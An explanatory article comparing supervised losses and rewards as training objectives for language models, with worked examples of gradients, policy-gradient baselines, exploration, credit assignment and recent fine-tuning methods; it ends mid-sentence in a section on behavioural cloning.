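# Rewards and supervised losses as training objectives, and the limits of human judgement as a reward

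## Losses, rewards and policies: the basic terms

Machine learning means building software by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. It suits tasks that people cannot specify precisely. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, sort such tasks by what people can supply. Most people can read handwriting, and although nobody can say exactly how they do it, they can label thousands of images with the correct letters. Hardly anyone can play chess at master level or control a national power grid well, but people can score an attempt once they have seen it.

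In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with given right answers, such as labelled images. The training signal is a supervised loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Reinforcement learning uses scored attempts instead, and its signal is a reward, a number that scores what the system did without specifying what it should have done. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both signals, usually the loss first and the reward afterwards. For much of what people want from a chatbot, the only score available is someone's opinion of the answer.

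### Models and gradient descent

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It combines an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question, with its parameters to produce an output. A very small model might have a single parameter, w, and multiply its input by w, while language models have billions of parameters.

Training means finding good values for the parameters, usually by gradient descent. This method requires a single number that measures how badly the model is doing. For each parameter, the training program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower that number, and how steeply. Together, these slopes are the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the number, and repeats the process.

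Suppose that a model multiplies its input by w, that w is 1, and that a training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 6. The model outputs 2, and the squared error is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so raising w slightly will lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, w moves to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero. To increase a number, such as a reward, the same procedure moves w in the direction that raises it.

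### Supervised loss and cross-entropy

The squared error in that example is a supervised loss, and it works well when the answer is a quantity, such as the profit a bank can expect from a credit-card customer. When the answer is a category, the simplest loss, as Barto and Dietterich describe it, is 0 if the model names the right category and 1 if it does not. In both cases, training lowers the average loss on the training examples in the hope of also lowering it on new examples. But a model can overfit, which means it fits a small or noisy set of training examples perfectly and still does badly on new ones.

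The 0/1 loss is a sensible way to grade a finished classifier, but it is useless for gradient descent. A tiny change to the parameters almost never flips an answer from wrong to right, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and there is no direction to move in. The standard way round this is to have the model give a probability to every possible answer, and to look at the probability p that it gave to the right one. The cross-entropy loss is then

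loss = −log p(right answer)

With natural logarithms, p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and p = 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, more than twenty times as much. The loss is zero when the right answer is given complete certainty, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

The probabilities come from softmax, a formula that raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of the model's raw score for each possible answer, then divides each result by the sum of the results. For instance, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

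A language model applies this to text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the right answer is the next token in the training text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its loss is the sum of their losses. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a reply, the reply has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02.

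Developers first train a language model this way on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the behaviour wanted. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, the loss function stays the same and the data change. The new data pair requests with good replies, and developers leave the tokens of the request out of the loss so that the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users will ask. Lambert's outline of the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, has about 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model of 2024 from the Allen Institute for AI, has about a million, most of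 them written by other language models.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning needs more vocabulary because the system in training takes actions that have consequences. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a person walking around in search of mobile-phone reception. The reward is the signal strength, which the phone displays at each spot. The display does not show which way to go for a better signal, and the person has no list of good spots to study beforehand, so they can only find good reception by moving and checking again.

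Lambert illustrates these terms with a thermostat that keeps a room at 70°F. The environment is the room, including everything the system can influence but not fully control, such as how quickly heat escapes. The state is the current temperature. The thermostat has two possible actions, turning the heater on or off. Its policy is its rule for choosing between them, given as a probability for each action in each state. The policy is close to random at the start of training. Training might lead to a sensible policy that turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and probability 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

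An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of the episode. If an episode has ten temperature readings and seven are in range, the return is 7. Many versions of reinforcement learning also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by about 0.73.

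The same policy can get different returns in different episodes because its choices, the environment, or both may be random. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

### The reward function and the value function

The reward function and the value function are easy to confuse. The reward function defines what earns reward. It is part of the task, and the designers write or choose it. The value function gives how much reward is still to come from a given situation if the system keeps its present policy. Textbooks define the value as the true average of that future reward, but a system in training has only its own estimate, which it revises with experience.

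Reward and value can differ widely, as the thermostat example shows. Suppose the room is at 62°F with ten readings to go, the heater adds two degrees per step, and the room loses one degree per step when the heater is off. The reward at 62°F is 0. Under the sensible policy, the next readings are 64, 66, 68 and 70, after which the temperature stays between 69 and 71. Eight of the ten readings fall in range, so the value of being at 62°F is 8. Under a policy that never switches the heater on, the value of being at 62°F is 0. Chess is a more extreme case, because a common reward function gives no reward until the game ends. A player choosing a move before then has to rely on an estimate of value.

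Further experience tends to correct a bad value estimate, because the rewards received will differ from those predicted, but nothing in training corrects a bad reward function. If a thermostat's designers enter 90 instead of 70 as the target temperature in its reward function, more training will make it better at overheating the room.

### A language model as a policy

The usual set-up for a language model is simpler than the thermostat's. The prompt is the situation, the model's whole reply is the action, and the policy is the model itself, since it assigns a probability to every possible reply. Lambert describes one prompt and one reply as a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a fixed collection and does not depend on the reply. The reward is typically a single number for the whole reply, without discounting, so the return equals the reward. Systems that hold long conversations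 or carry out tasks in many steps need the fuller set-up, in which an episode contains many actions.

There is another difference from the thermostat, which begins with a random policy and has little to lose. A pretrained language model can already do a great deal, and hard training on a reward may damage that. Developers therefore keep track of how far the policy has moved, and the standard measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

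KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome) × log [ P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ]

Suppose a model can give only two replies, A and B, and reward training raises its probability of choosing A from 50% to 90%. The KL divergence of the new policy, P, from the old policy, Q, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the policy had not changed. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q changes the result, here to about 0.51.

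Developers commonly multiply the KL divergence by a constant, which sets how strict the penalty is, and subtract the result from the reward. Suppose reply A earns a reward of 1 and reply B earns 0. Increasing the probability of A from 50% to 90% raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With a constant of 1, the penalty reduces that to about 0.53, which is still slightly better than the original 0.5. With a constant of 2, the total drops to about 0.16, which is worse than making no change.

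### Three forms of human feedback

People can tell a learning system what they want in three main ways. They can give demonstrations, doing the task themselves for the system to imitate. They can give ratings, marking what the system did with a number or a simple good or bad. An early example in Lambert's history of the field is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person repeatedly scored a system's actions as it learned. Or they can make comparisons, picking the better of two attempts. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons between stretches of play to train systems on Atari video games.

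Demonstrations can be used directly in a supervised loss. A rating can serve as a reward because it is a number, but a comparison has to be converted into one first. This is usually done with a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict the score a judge would give. Training a policy to score well with a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

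### One task, set up twice

One example task is summarising posts from an internet forum. A long post describes a quarrel over unpaid rent, and its author has added a one-line summary: "Flatmate owes me two months' rent, should I ask him to leave?"

Set up with a loss, the task uses that line as the reference text. The model reads the post, and the loss depends on how much probability it gives to exactly those words in that order. The model does not have to write anything of its own. Set up with a reward, the task has no reference text. The model writes a summary, perhaps "My flatmate has stopped paying, do I throw him out?", and a single score comes back, 0.8 for example. *On the Generalization of SFT* puts the two objectives next to each other in symbols, and in words they come to this:

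- Supervised fine-tuning lowers the average of −log π(reference summary | post), over the posts and references in a dataset.
- Reinforcement learning raises the average of r(post, summary), over the posts in a dataset and the summaries that the policy itself writes.

Here π is the policy, the vertical bar means "given", and r is the reward.

The formulas in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning language models, also differ in where the text comes from. The references exist before training starts, but the current policy generates the summaries in the second objective, so they change as the policy changes. Data generated this way is called on-policy.

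The two set-ups are often used one after the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) first fine-tuned language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to predict the reference summaries in a collection of Reddit posts. It then trained them with reinforcement learning, using a reward model's output as a single reward for the whole summary. The reward was shifted so that the reference summaries scored 0 on average, so a positive score means that the reward model rates a summary above the average reference score. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model it started from.

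Both objectives stand in for the same goal, a good summary. What information does a correct answer give a learner that a score does not, and is the difference more than notation? How much of what people want can a single number express? How does training affect the system when that number is a person's judgement of its output?

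## What a right answer tells the learner and what a reward tells it

Suppose a program looks at a handwritten 7 and outputs 1. A teacher could reply "this is a 7" or just "wrong". The first reply is instructive feedback, which specifies the correct output and would be the same whatever the program guessed. "Wrong" is evaluative feedback. It grades the guess the program made, so it rules out 1 but leaves nine other digits open. A finer grade doesn't specify the correct output either. A summary that scores 0.8 might be the best one possible or a mediocre one, and the score does not show which words to change.

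Supervised losses use instructive feedback, while rewards give evaluative feedback. Barto and Dietterich use their example of the person searching for phone reception to show two further differences. The first is where the data come from. A program that reads handwriting has no influence over which letters people send it, while the person with the phone decides which spot to test next. The second is the goal. A supervised learner has to predict well across all the inputs it is likely to receive, but the phone user needs only one good spot, not an accurate map of the bad ones.

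One could define the loss at any spot in the phone search as the signal at the best spot minus the signal at that spot, a quantity known as regret. Barto and Dietterich point out that nobody can calculate regret without knowing where the best spot is, and anyone who knows that no longer needs to search.

A learner that works from rewards must spend some of its time on inferior actions, however clever its search, because it can only find out which of two actions is better by trying both. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory will recognise the name and can stop there. Someone looking for the strongest phone signal in a valley can't tell from one reading of three bars whether it is the best available or the worst, and has to compare it with readings from other spots.

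### How a label and a reward change the probabilities

The difference also appears in the calculations that update the model. Take a policy that chooses among a few options using softmax, whose raw scores are called logits. If the logit of option k rises slightly, the log-probability of option a changes at the rate

(1 if k is a, otherwise 0) − π(k)

Raising an option's own logit therefore makes it more likely, and raising any other logit makes it less likely.

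With a label, the loss is −log π(right option). Gradient descent raises the right option's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other option's logit in proportion to that option's probability.

With a reward r(a) for each option a, the aim is to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum over all options of π(a) × r(a). Writing ∇ for the gradient:

∇J = sum over a of r(a) × ∇π(a)

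The training program cannot calculate this sum directly, because it would need the reward of every option and it only receives the reward of the option that the policy chose. A rule from calculus gets round the problem. The slope of log π(a) equals the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), so ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a). Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = sum over a of π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

Each term is now weighted by the probability π(a), so the sum is an average over the policy's own choices, which the program can estimate by sampling. It samples a choice a from the policy, collects the reward r(a), and moves the logits in proportion to r(a) × ∇log π(a). Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and the simplest is REINFORCE.

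The reward appears in the final formula only as a multiplier, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how the reward would have changed if the output had been slightly different. Any process that returns a number can therefore supply the reward, such as a stopwatch, a program that runs tests on code, the final result of a game, or a person's opinion. Even the 0/1 score, which gradient descent cannot use as a loss, works as a reward, because the expected score changes smoothly as the probabilities change, even though each individual score is either 0 or 1.

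### An example with three options

Suppose the policy gives three options the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third option is right. With a step size of 1, a label moves the three logits by

(−0.7, −0.2, +0.9)

Now replace the label with a reward of 1 for the third option and 0 for the others. Only the third term of the sum survives, and it carries the probability 0.1, so the expected reward gradient is

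0.1 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) = (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09)

The expected reward gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from the label but is a tenth as large. One step with the label raises the probability of the right option from 10% to about 32%, while one step along the expected reward gradient raises it to about 11%.

Even that small step is an average over many trials. In any single trial, the policy has a 90% chance of picking a wrong option, in which case the reward and the product are both 0 and the logits do not change. It has a 10% chance of picking the third option and taking the same full step that the label would have produced. The policy therefore needs ten trials, on average, to take the step that the label produces in one.

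### Baselines

Wrong choices produced no change in that example because their reward was 0. Developers usually subtract a number called a baseline from the reward, so that the update becomes (r(a) − b) × ∇log π(a). A natural choice for b is the average reward, here 0.1. The three possible updates are then:

| Option chosen | Chance | Reward minus baseline | Change in the three logits |
|---|---|---|---|
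| First (wrong) | 70% | −0.1 | (−0.03, +0.02, +0.01) |
| Second (wrong) | 20% | −0.1 | (+0.07, −0.08, +0.01) |
| Third (right) | 10% | +0.9 | (−0.63, −0.18, +0.81) |

The average of these rows, weighted by their chances, is (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), exactly as before. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the option chosen, because the changes in log-probability average to zero over the policy's own choices. The baseline affects how the learning is spread over the trials. Every trial now changes the policy, and a wrong choice becomes less likely to recur. But the correction is crude. When the policy wrongly chooses the first option, the feedback shows only that this option did worse than average, and the second option gains more than the third, although the second is wrong too.

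The baseline reduces the variance of the updates by a little under a fifth in this example, but it matters much more when all the rewards are large. Suppose the right option earns 11 and the wrong ones earn 10. Without a baseline, choosing the first option moves the logits by (+3, −2, −1), a big step in the wrong direction. Such steps would cancel out over enough trials, but they would make training very erratic. Subtracting the new average of 10.1 brings back the small updates in the table.

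If every option earned the same reward, the expected gradient would be zero. Barto and Dietterich make the same observation, noting that a supervised learner can compute a gradient from each example separately, while a gradient based on rewards depends on the relative rewards of two or more actions.

The true average reward is rarely available, so developers estimate it. For language models, they often sample several answers to the same prompt and subtract the mean score from each answer's score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, is built around this comparison. Its weakness is that if every answer in the group fails, all the differences are zero and the group contributes no preference between answers.

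### Exploration

A policy gets rewards only for what it tries. If the right option has a probability of one in a million, the policy will need about a million trials to try it once, and if the probability is zero, it never will. Where the probability is one in a million, a label would correct the policy on the first example.

Rewards can also lead a policy away from the best option. Suppose one option earns 0.5, another earns 1, and the policy happens to try the 0.5 option first. Training makes that option more likely and the better one less likely, which reduces the chance that the policy ever tries the better one. Barto and Dietterich describe this as a conflict between exploitation (using what has worked so far) and exploration (trying something else to learn more). Supervised learning has no such conflict unless the learner can influence which examples it receives.

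In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) measured how often a policy has nothing to learn from. In one test, a small language model had to produce a sequence of eight binary digits and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. An untrained model succeeds about once in 256 attempts. Kaddour sampled 32 attempts for each prompt, and at the start of training all 32 failed for roughly 90% of the prompts.

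This helps to explain why developers of language models usually train with a supervised loss first. A model that has already learned from text and demonstrations will succeed often enough for the rewards to be useful. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training with pass/fail rewards, gives a small-scale example. Its maze-solving model was trained briefly with a supervised loss before any reward training, to make sure that it solved at least some mazes.

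### Credit assignment

Most tasks involve more than one choice. Barto noted in 1995 that evaluative feedback generally reflects the consequences of everything the system has done so far, so it does not identify which actions deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

The log-probabilities of the tokens in a language model's reply add up, so the update for the reply is the sum of the updates for its tokens, all multiplied by the same reward. Suppose a model writes a 200-line solution to a mathematics problem, makes a sign error on line 150, and gets the answer wrong. With a baseline subtracted, the reward is negative, and training makes the 149 correct lines less likely along with the mistake. A pointless digression in a successful solution becomes more likely for the same reason. These errors cancel out only over many attempts, as good steps appear more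 often in successes than in failures. A supervised loss avoids this because every token has its own right answer.

Kaddour's experiments show how much depends on whether partly correct answers earn a reward. Kaddour compared four training methods on the task of writing a sequence of 0s and 1s in reverse order. When the reward reflected how many symbols were right, all four methods got at least 99% of the symbols right on sequences of ten. When only a perfect sequence earned a reward, GRPO still got about half of the ten-symbol sequences wrong at the end of training, and two of the other methods got more than 95% of them wrong. The method that Kaddour proposes got 7.4% wrong, so a better algorithm can learn a good deal from sparse rewards. Kaddour's method turns the scores of a group of attempts into target probabilities and then fits the policy to them with a cross-entropy loss.

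### Information per example

One way to compare the two signals is to measure the information each carries, in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A label that picks out one of K options carries up to log₂ K bits on average, with the maximum reached when all the options are equally likely beforehand. For ten digits, the maximum is about 3.3 bits.

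A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, and only if the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

This is about a seventh of what the label provides to a program guessing digits at random. A success carries 3.3 bits, because it reveals the right answer just as a label would, while a failure carries only 0.15. At a success rate of 1%, the average drops to about 0.08 bits.

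Demonstrations provide more information than rewards, and the gap widens as outputs get longer. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of a demonstration can provide some information. In reward training, the model wrote the text itself, so only the score provides new information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when replies run to thousands of tokens, a model absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token from reward training as from supervised training.

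The article also reports a test of one consequence of the estimate. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. If rewards supply little information, a very small add-on should be able to store what the model learns from them. In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest possible add-on has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons did worse than training the whole model once the dataset became too large for them. These results fit the estimate, although they do not measure the information directly.

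*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, treats why reward training works at all for language models as an open puzzle, since a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. Bits measure the amount of information, not how useful it is. Many of the bits in a demonstration concern the writer's choice of words or other details that nobody cares about, whereas the single bit from a mathematics checker is about whether the answer is correct.

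### Reading digits with rewards alone

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, compared training with rewards and training with labels on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Researchers normally train a classifier on it with labels and a cross-entropy loss. In Osband's reward version, the network sees an image, picks a digit at random according to its own probabilities, and receives 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. It never sees the label. Osband trained a small network this way for 10,000 updates of 100 images each, trained an identical network with labels, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

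The network trained with the standard policy gradient made more errors than the one trained on labels. Some of the extra errors come from random sampling, so Osband let the network make more guesses about each image, up to 100, which reduced the errors only to a certain level. Osband then used the true labels to compute the exact expected reward gradient, which is what an unlimited number of guesses would give. The network trained on that gradient still made more errors than the one trained on labels.

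The rest of the gap comes from the factor of 0.1 in the three-option example. With a single image, a larger step size would compensate for it. With many images, the factor is different for each one, because it equals the probability p that the network currently gives to the right answer. The table shows how far each signal pushes up the logit of the right answer, on average and with a step size of 1:

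| Probability of the right answer | Push from a label | Average push from a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Labels push hardest on the images that the network gets most wrong, whereas rewards push hardest on those it gets right about half the time and barely affect those it nearly always gets wrong. The table shows that the standard method pushes less on an image the network gets right 99% of the time than on one it gets right 50% of the time. Osband claims the reverse, which is true of the factor p but not of the push as a whole, though both are small for hard images.

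Osband multiplies each update by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when an unlikely guess is right and close to 0 when an unlikely guess is wrong. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct guess at the third option in the earlier example would keep about 76% of its update, and a wrong guess at the second would keep about 31%. This shifts the training towards hard images, and it closed roughly half the gap to the network trained on labels. The network still received only rewards, so that half of the gap was due to how the standard method used them.

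The ideal baseline for an image is the network's true chance of being right, but calculating it requires the label. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026), which uses the same digit task, substitutes the sum of the squares of the network's own probabilities. This is the chance the network would have of being right if its probabilities were accurate. In the three-option example, it comes to 0.54, far above the true figure of 0.1, because the policy puts most of its probability on a wrong option.

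Kaddour repeated the digit task and reports error rates of 5.3% for the standard policy gradient and 2.9% for the method based on target probabilities. Much of the improvement came from images on which the network kept confusing the right digit with one particular wrong digit. After a wrong guess, Kaddour's method lowers the probability of the guessed digit.

MNIST is an easy case because it has only ten options, so an untrained network gets about one guess in ten right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* ran a similar comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories. Training with labels produced steady gains, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with many guesses per photograph. The paper's own method keeps the pass/fail rewards but divides the sum of the updates from successful guesses by the number of successes, whereas REINFORCE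 divides it by the total number of guesses. If one guess in a hundred succeeds, its update becomes a hundred times larger, which cancels the factor p. With enough guesses per photograph, the results came close to those of training with labels. Extra computation can therefore replace the label in this task if some of the guesses succeed.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's behaviour

In Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games, treats supervised learning as a special case of learning from rewards. In his view, its most important simplifying assumption is that the information given to the algorithm does not depend on the algorithm's behaviour. An image of a 7, for example, has the same label whether the network guesses 1 or 7, and the label can be assigned before the network is built.

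According to Christiano, supervised learning therefore needs no deliberate exploration, and developers can reuse the data. A set of labelled digits can train any number of networks, with any number of passes through the data. Scored guesses go out of date, because they record how well an earlier version of the policy did on the things it tended to try. In Kaddour's eight-symbol task, GRPO finished with an error rate of 4.3% with one update per batch of attempts, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with 16. Scored guesses can therefore be reused, but the results are hard to predict.

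Christiano's criterion also distinguishes whether feedback is a score from whether it depends on what the learner did, though the two usually go together. Suppose a teacher scored all ten digits for every image, giving a 1 to the right digit and a 0 to the others. The network would receive only scores, but it could calculate the expected reward gradient exactly without making a guess.

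## Whether the difference is more than notation

A teacher who scores all ten digits for every image gives the network as much information as a label would. This suggests that losses and rewards could be two notations for the same thing, and researchers have tried to rewrite each as the other. The rewriting works better in one direction than the other. It also hides where the training data come from, which has made a large difference in experiments on language models.

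### Converting one signal into the other

Any supervised task can become a reinforcement learning task. Barto and Dietterich do this by defining the reward so that it rises as the loss falls. If the reward is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, a network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 receives −0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 receives −2.30. Barto and Dietterich see no clear reason to do this, because it makes the problem harder. The network would receive the reward but not the label, and would have to find out by trial and error which digit raises the reward.

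A reward cannot, in general, be converted into a supervised loss. A supervised learner tries to reproduce a function whose values it has seen at the training points, such as the letter that belongs to each image, while a reinforcement learner has to find the action with the highest reward without being told which one it is. Regret, the shortfall from the best available reward, has the form of a loss, but as in the phone search, nobody can measure it without already knowing the best action. Regret also adds no information to the reward, because the best available reward is fixed and anything that lowers regret raises the reward by the same amount. The learner still has to search for the best action.

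Supervised learning can help with the search. The phone user could record the signal at many spots, train a model to predict the signal anywhere, and walk to the spot with the highest prediction. But a low loss does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose three spots have true signals of 1, 4 and 5. If a model predicts 1, 4.6 and 4.5, its errors are small, but the user walks to the second spot instead of the third. Predictions of 10, 20 and 90 would be far less accurate but would lead the user to the third spot, where the signal is strongest. Barto and Dietterich therefore describe methods that also require the model to rank the recorded spots correctly, and they note that these problems are not equivalent to supervised learning.

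Some algorithms share features of both kinds of training. A chess program can learn a value function by adjusting its estimate for each position towards its estimate for the position that follows. Each adjustment resembles a supervised example, with a position as the input and a value as the right answer. However, the program computes that value from its own estimates instead of receiving it from a teacher, and both the targets and the positions it reaches will change as it learns. Barto and Dietterich accept that modern methods can blur the distinctions they draw or even make them irrelevant.

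### Christiano's case for a single name

In the Arbital article, Christiano argues for calling both kinds of training reinforcement learning. He wanted a word for all training in which the algorithm receives its objective as numbers, because he considered this the important category for his work on keeping AI systems under human control. He had been using "supervised" and decided this was probably a mistake.

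Christiano starts from Sutton and Barto's textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. He reads "what to do" broadly enough to include internal steps, such as forming a representation of an image or allocating memory. The environment is then whatever process computes the reward, such as a board game, a human reviewer or a program that checks logical formulas. Supervised learning fits the definition because a dataset and a loss function together define a reward. Christiano acknowledges that this is much broader than what people usually mean by "reinforcement learning".

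Christiano's proposal relies only on converting losses to rewards, which is the direction that works, and he cites Barto in support. Grouping the two signals under one name makes sense for studying whether people can express what they want as a number, since that problem arises with both. The grouping is less helpful for predicting what a particular training run will do to a model. Christiano's observation that the data in supervised learning do not depend on the learner's behaviour is more useful for that.

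### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Supervised fine-tuning can also be written in the notation of reinforcement learning. Let x be a prompt and y* the reference reply. Fine-tuning moves the parameters along ∇log π(y* | x), which involves no sampling. *On the Generalization of SFT* turns this into an average over the policy's own replies by giving a reward of 1 to a reply that matches the reference exactly, giving 0 to every other reply, and dividing by the reply's probability:

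∇log π(y* | x) = sum over y of π(y | x) × [r(y) / π(y | x)] × ∇log π(y | x)

Here r(y) is 1 if y = y* and 0 otherwise. Every term disappears except the one for the reference reply, where the two probabilities cancel. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a policy gradient with a reward for exact matches and a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability the policy gives the reference. In the earlier example with three options, p was 0.1, so the weight was 10 and the step from the label was ten times as large as the expected step from the reward.

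The two sides of the equation are equal, but nobody could train a language model with the right-hand side. If a reference reply has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The policy would have to sample more than a billion replies, on average, to produce it once and receive the reward.

Written this way, the reward is zero for a summary that expresses the same thing as the reference in different words. The weight is largest for the replies to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Fine-tuned models tend to do badly on problems unlike their training examples, and *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes this to the combination of reward and weight. In its account, the combination concentrates training on a few improbable pieces of text that the model has to match exactly.

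### Cancelling the weight

The paper's remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss by p to cancel the 1/p. It does this separately for each token, because the probability of a whole reply is too small to work with, and treats the probability as a fixed number when computing the gradient. A reference token with a probability of 50% under the model therefore contributes half its usual gradient, and one with a probability of 1% contributes a hundredth. The model still learns from demonstrations, but the tokens it would almost never have written have little effect on training.

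*On the Generalization of SFT* tested the method on five models, using 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five sets of test problems:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
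| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes made models worse. On a set of olympiad problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.88 to 12.63, while the corrected version raised it to 27.08.

These results are in tension with the digit experiments. For reading digits and classifying photographs, researchers improved reward training by removing the factor p, which made it more like training on labels. Dynamic Fine-Tuning puts the same factor into training on labels, also with a reported improvement. A likely explanation is that a low probability means different things in the two cases. An image of a 7 has one right label, so a network that gives it a low probability is wrong. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, each with many wordings, so a low probability may only mean that the writer chose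 a phrase the model would not have, in which case ignoring those tokens does little damage.

That explanation suggests that Dynamic Fine-Tuning should do worse when the demonstrations contain facts the model does not know. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the method on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B, and the results partly fit this prediction. The model's average score was 31.38 before training. With 10,000 training examples, it rose to 33.37 after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 29.19 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. With 30,000, Dynamic Fine-Tuning improved the score, but by less than ordinary fine-tuning did. With 100,000, Dynamic Fine-Tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 38.06 to 35.71.

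Zhu and colleagues attribute the instability to a feedback loop. Tokens that already have a high probability get more weight, training raises their probability further, and the model learns from a shrinking part of the data while drifting away from where it started. Their analysis begins with the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for any positive u. The expected reward for exactly matching a demonstration equals the probability p of a match, which is at least 1 + log p. Ordinary fine-tuning raises this lower bound. The bound is close when p is 0.9, at about 0.895, and useless when p is 0.1, at about −1.30. They prove that the weights in Dynamic Fine-Tuning give a closer bound whenever the model assigns different probabilities to different demonstrations, but the bound gets worse as training makes those probabilities more unequal.

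Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning adds a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model. It scored 42.03 on the medical questions after training on 10,000 examples. The penalty alone does not explain this result, because adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning produced 30.95, slightly below the original model's score. The penalty mattered less in mathematics. It helped with 10,000 and 100,000 examples, but with 30,000 the version without it scored slightly higher, 27.66 to 27.18.

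### Who produces the data and who gives the answers

Reweighting changes how much a model learns from each demonstration, but somebody else still wrote the demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in two respects: who produces the data, and whether the feedback is an answer or a score. Either can change without the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Feedback is a right answer | Feedback is a score |
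|---|---|---|
| **A fixed source produced the data** | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline reinforcement learning |
| **The learner produces the data** | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour with scores attached, such as last year's chatbot conversations and users' ratings of them. Training can make the replies that scored well more likely, but it cannot test how a reply outside the recorded data would have scored.

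In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a reply, and a second model, the teacher, gives the probabilities it would assign to the next token at each position. The learner trains to match these probabilities. It gets a complete target at every position, as in supervised fine-tuning, but the text leading up to each position is text the learner wrote itself.

Barto and Dietterich show why the difference matters with the example of a program that learns to steer a car by copying an expert driver, a method called behavioural cloning. The recordings only include positions that a good driver gets into. If the program lets the car's right wheels go over the edge of the road, it is in a position that never appeared in training. It has not learned how to recover, and may leave the road completely. A program that is 99.99% accurate on the expert's positions can still crash because of the remaining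 0.01%. The developers of ALVINN, an early self-steering vehicle, dealt with this by generating artificial training examples in which the car was far off course.

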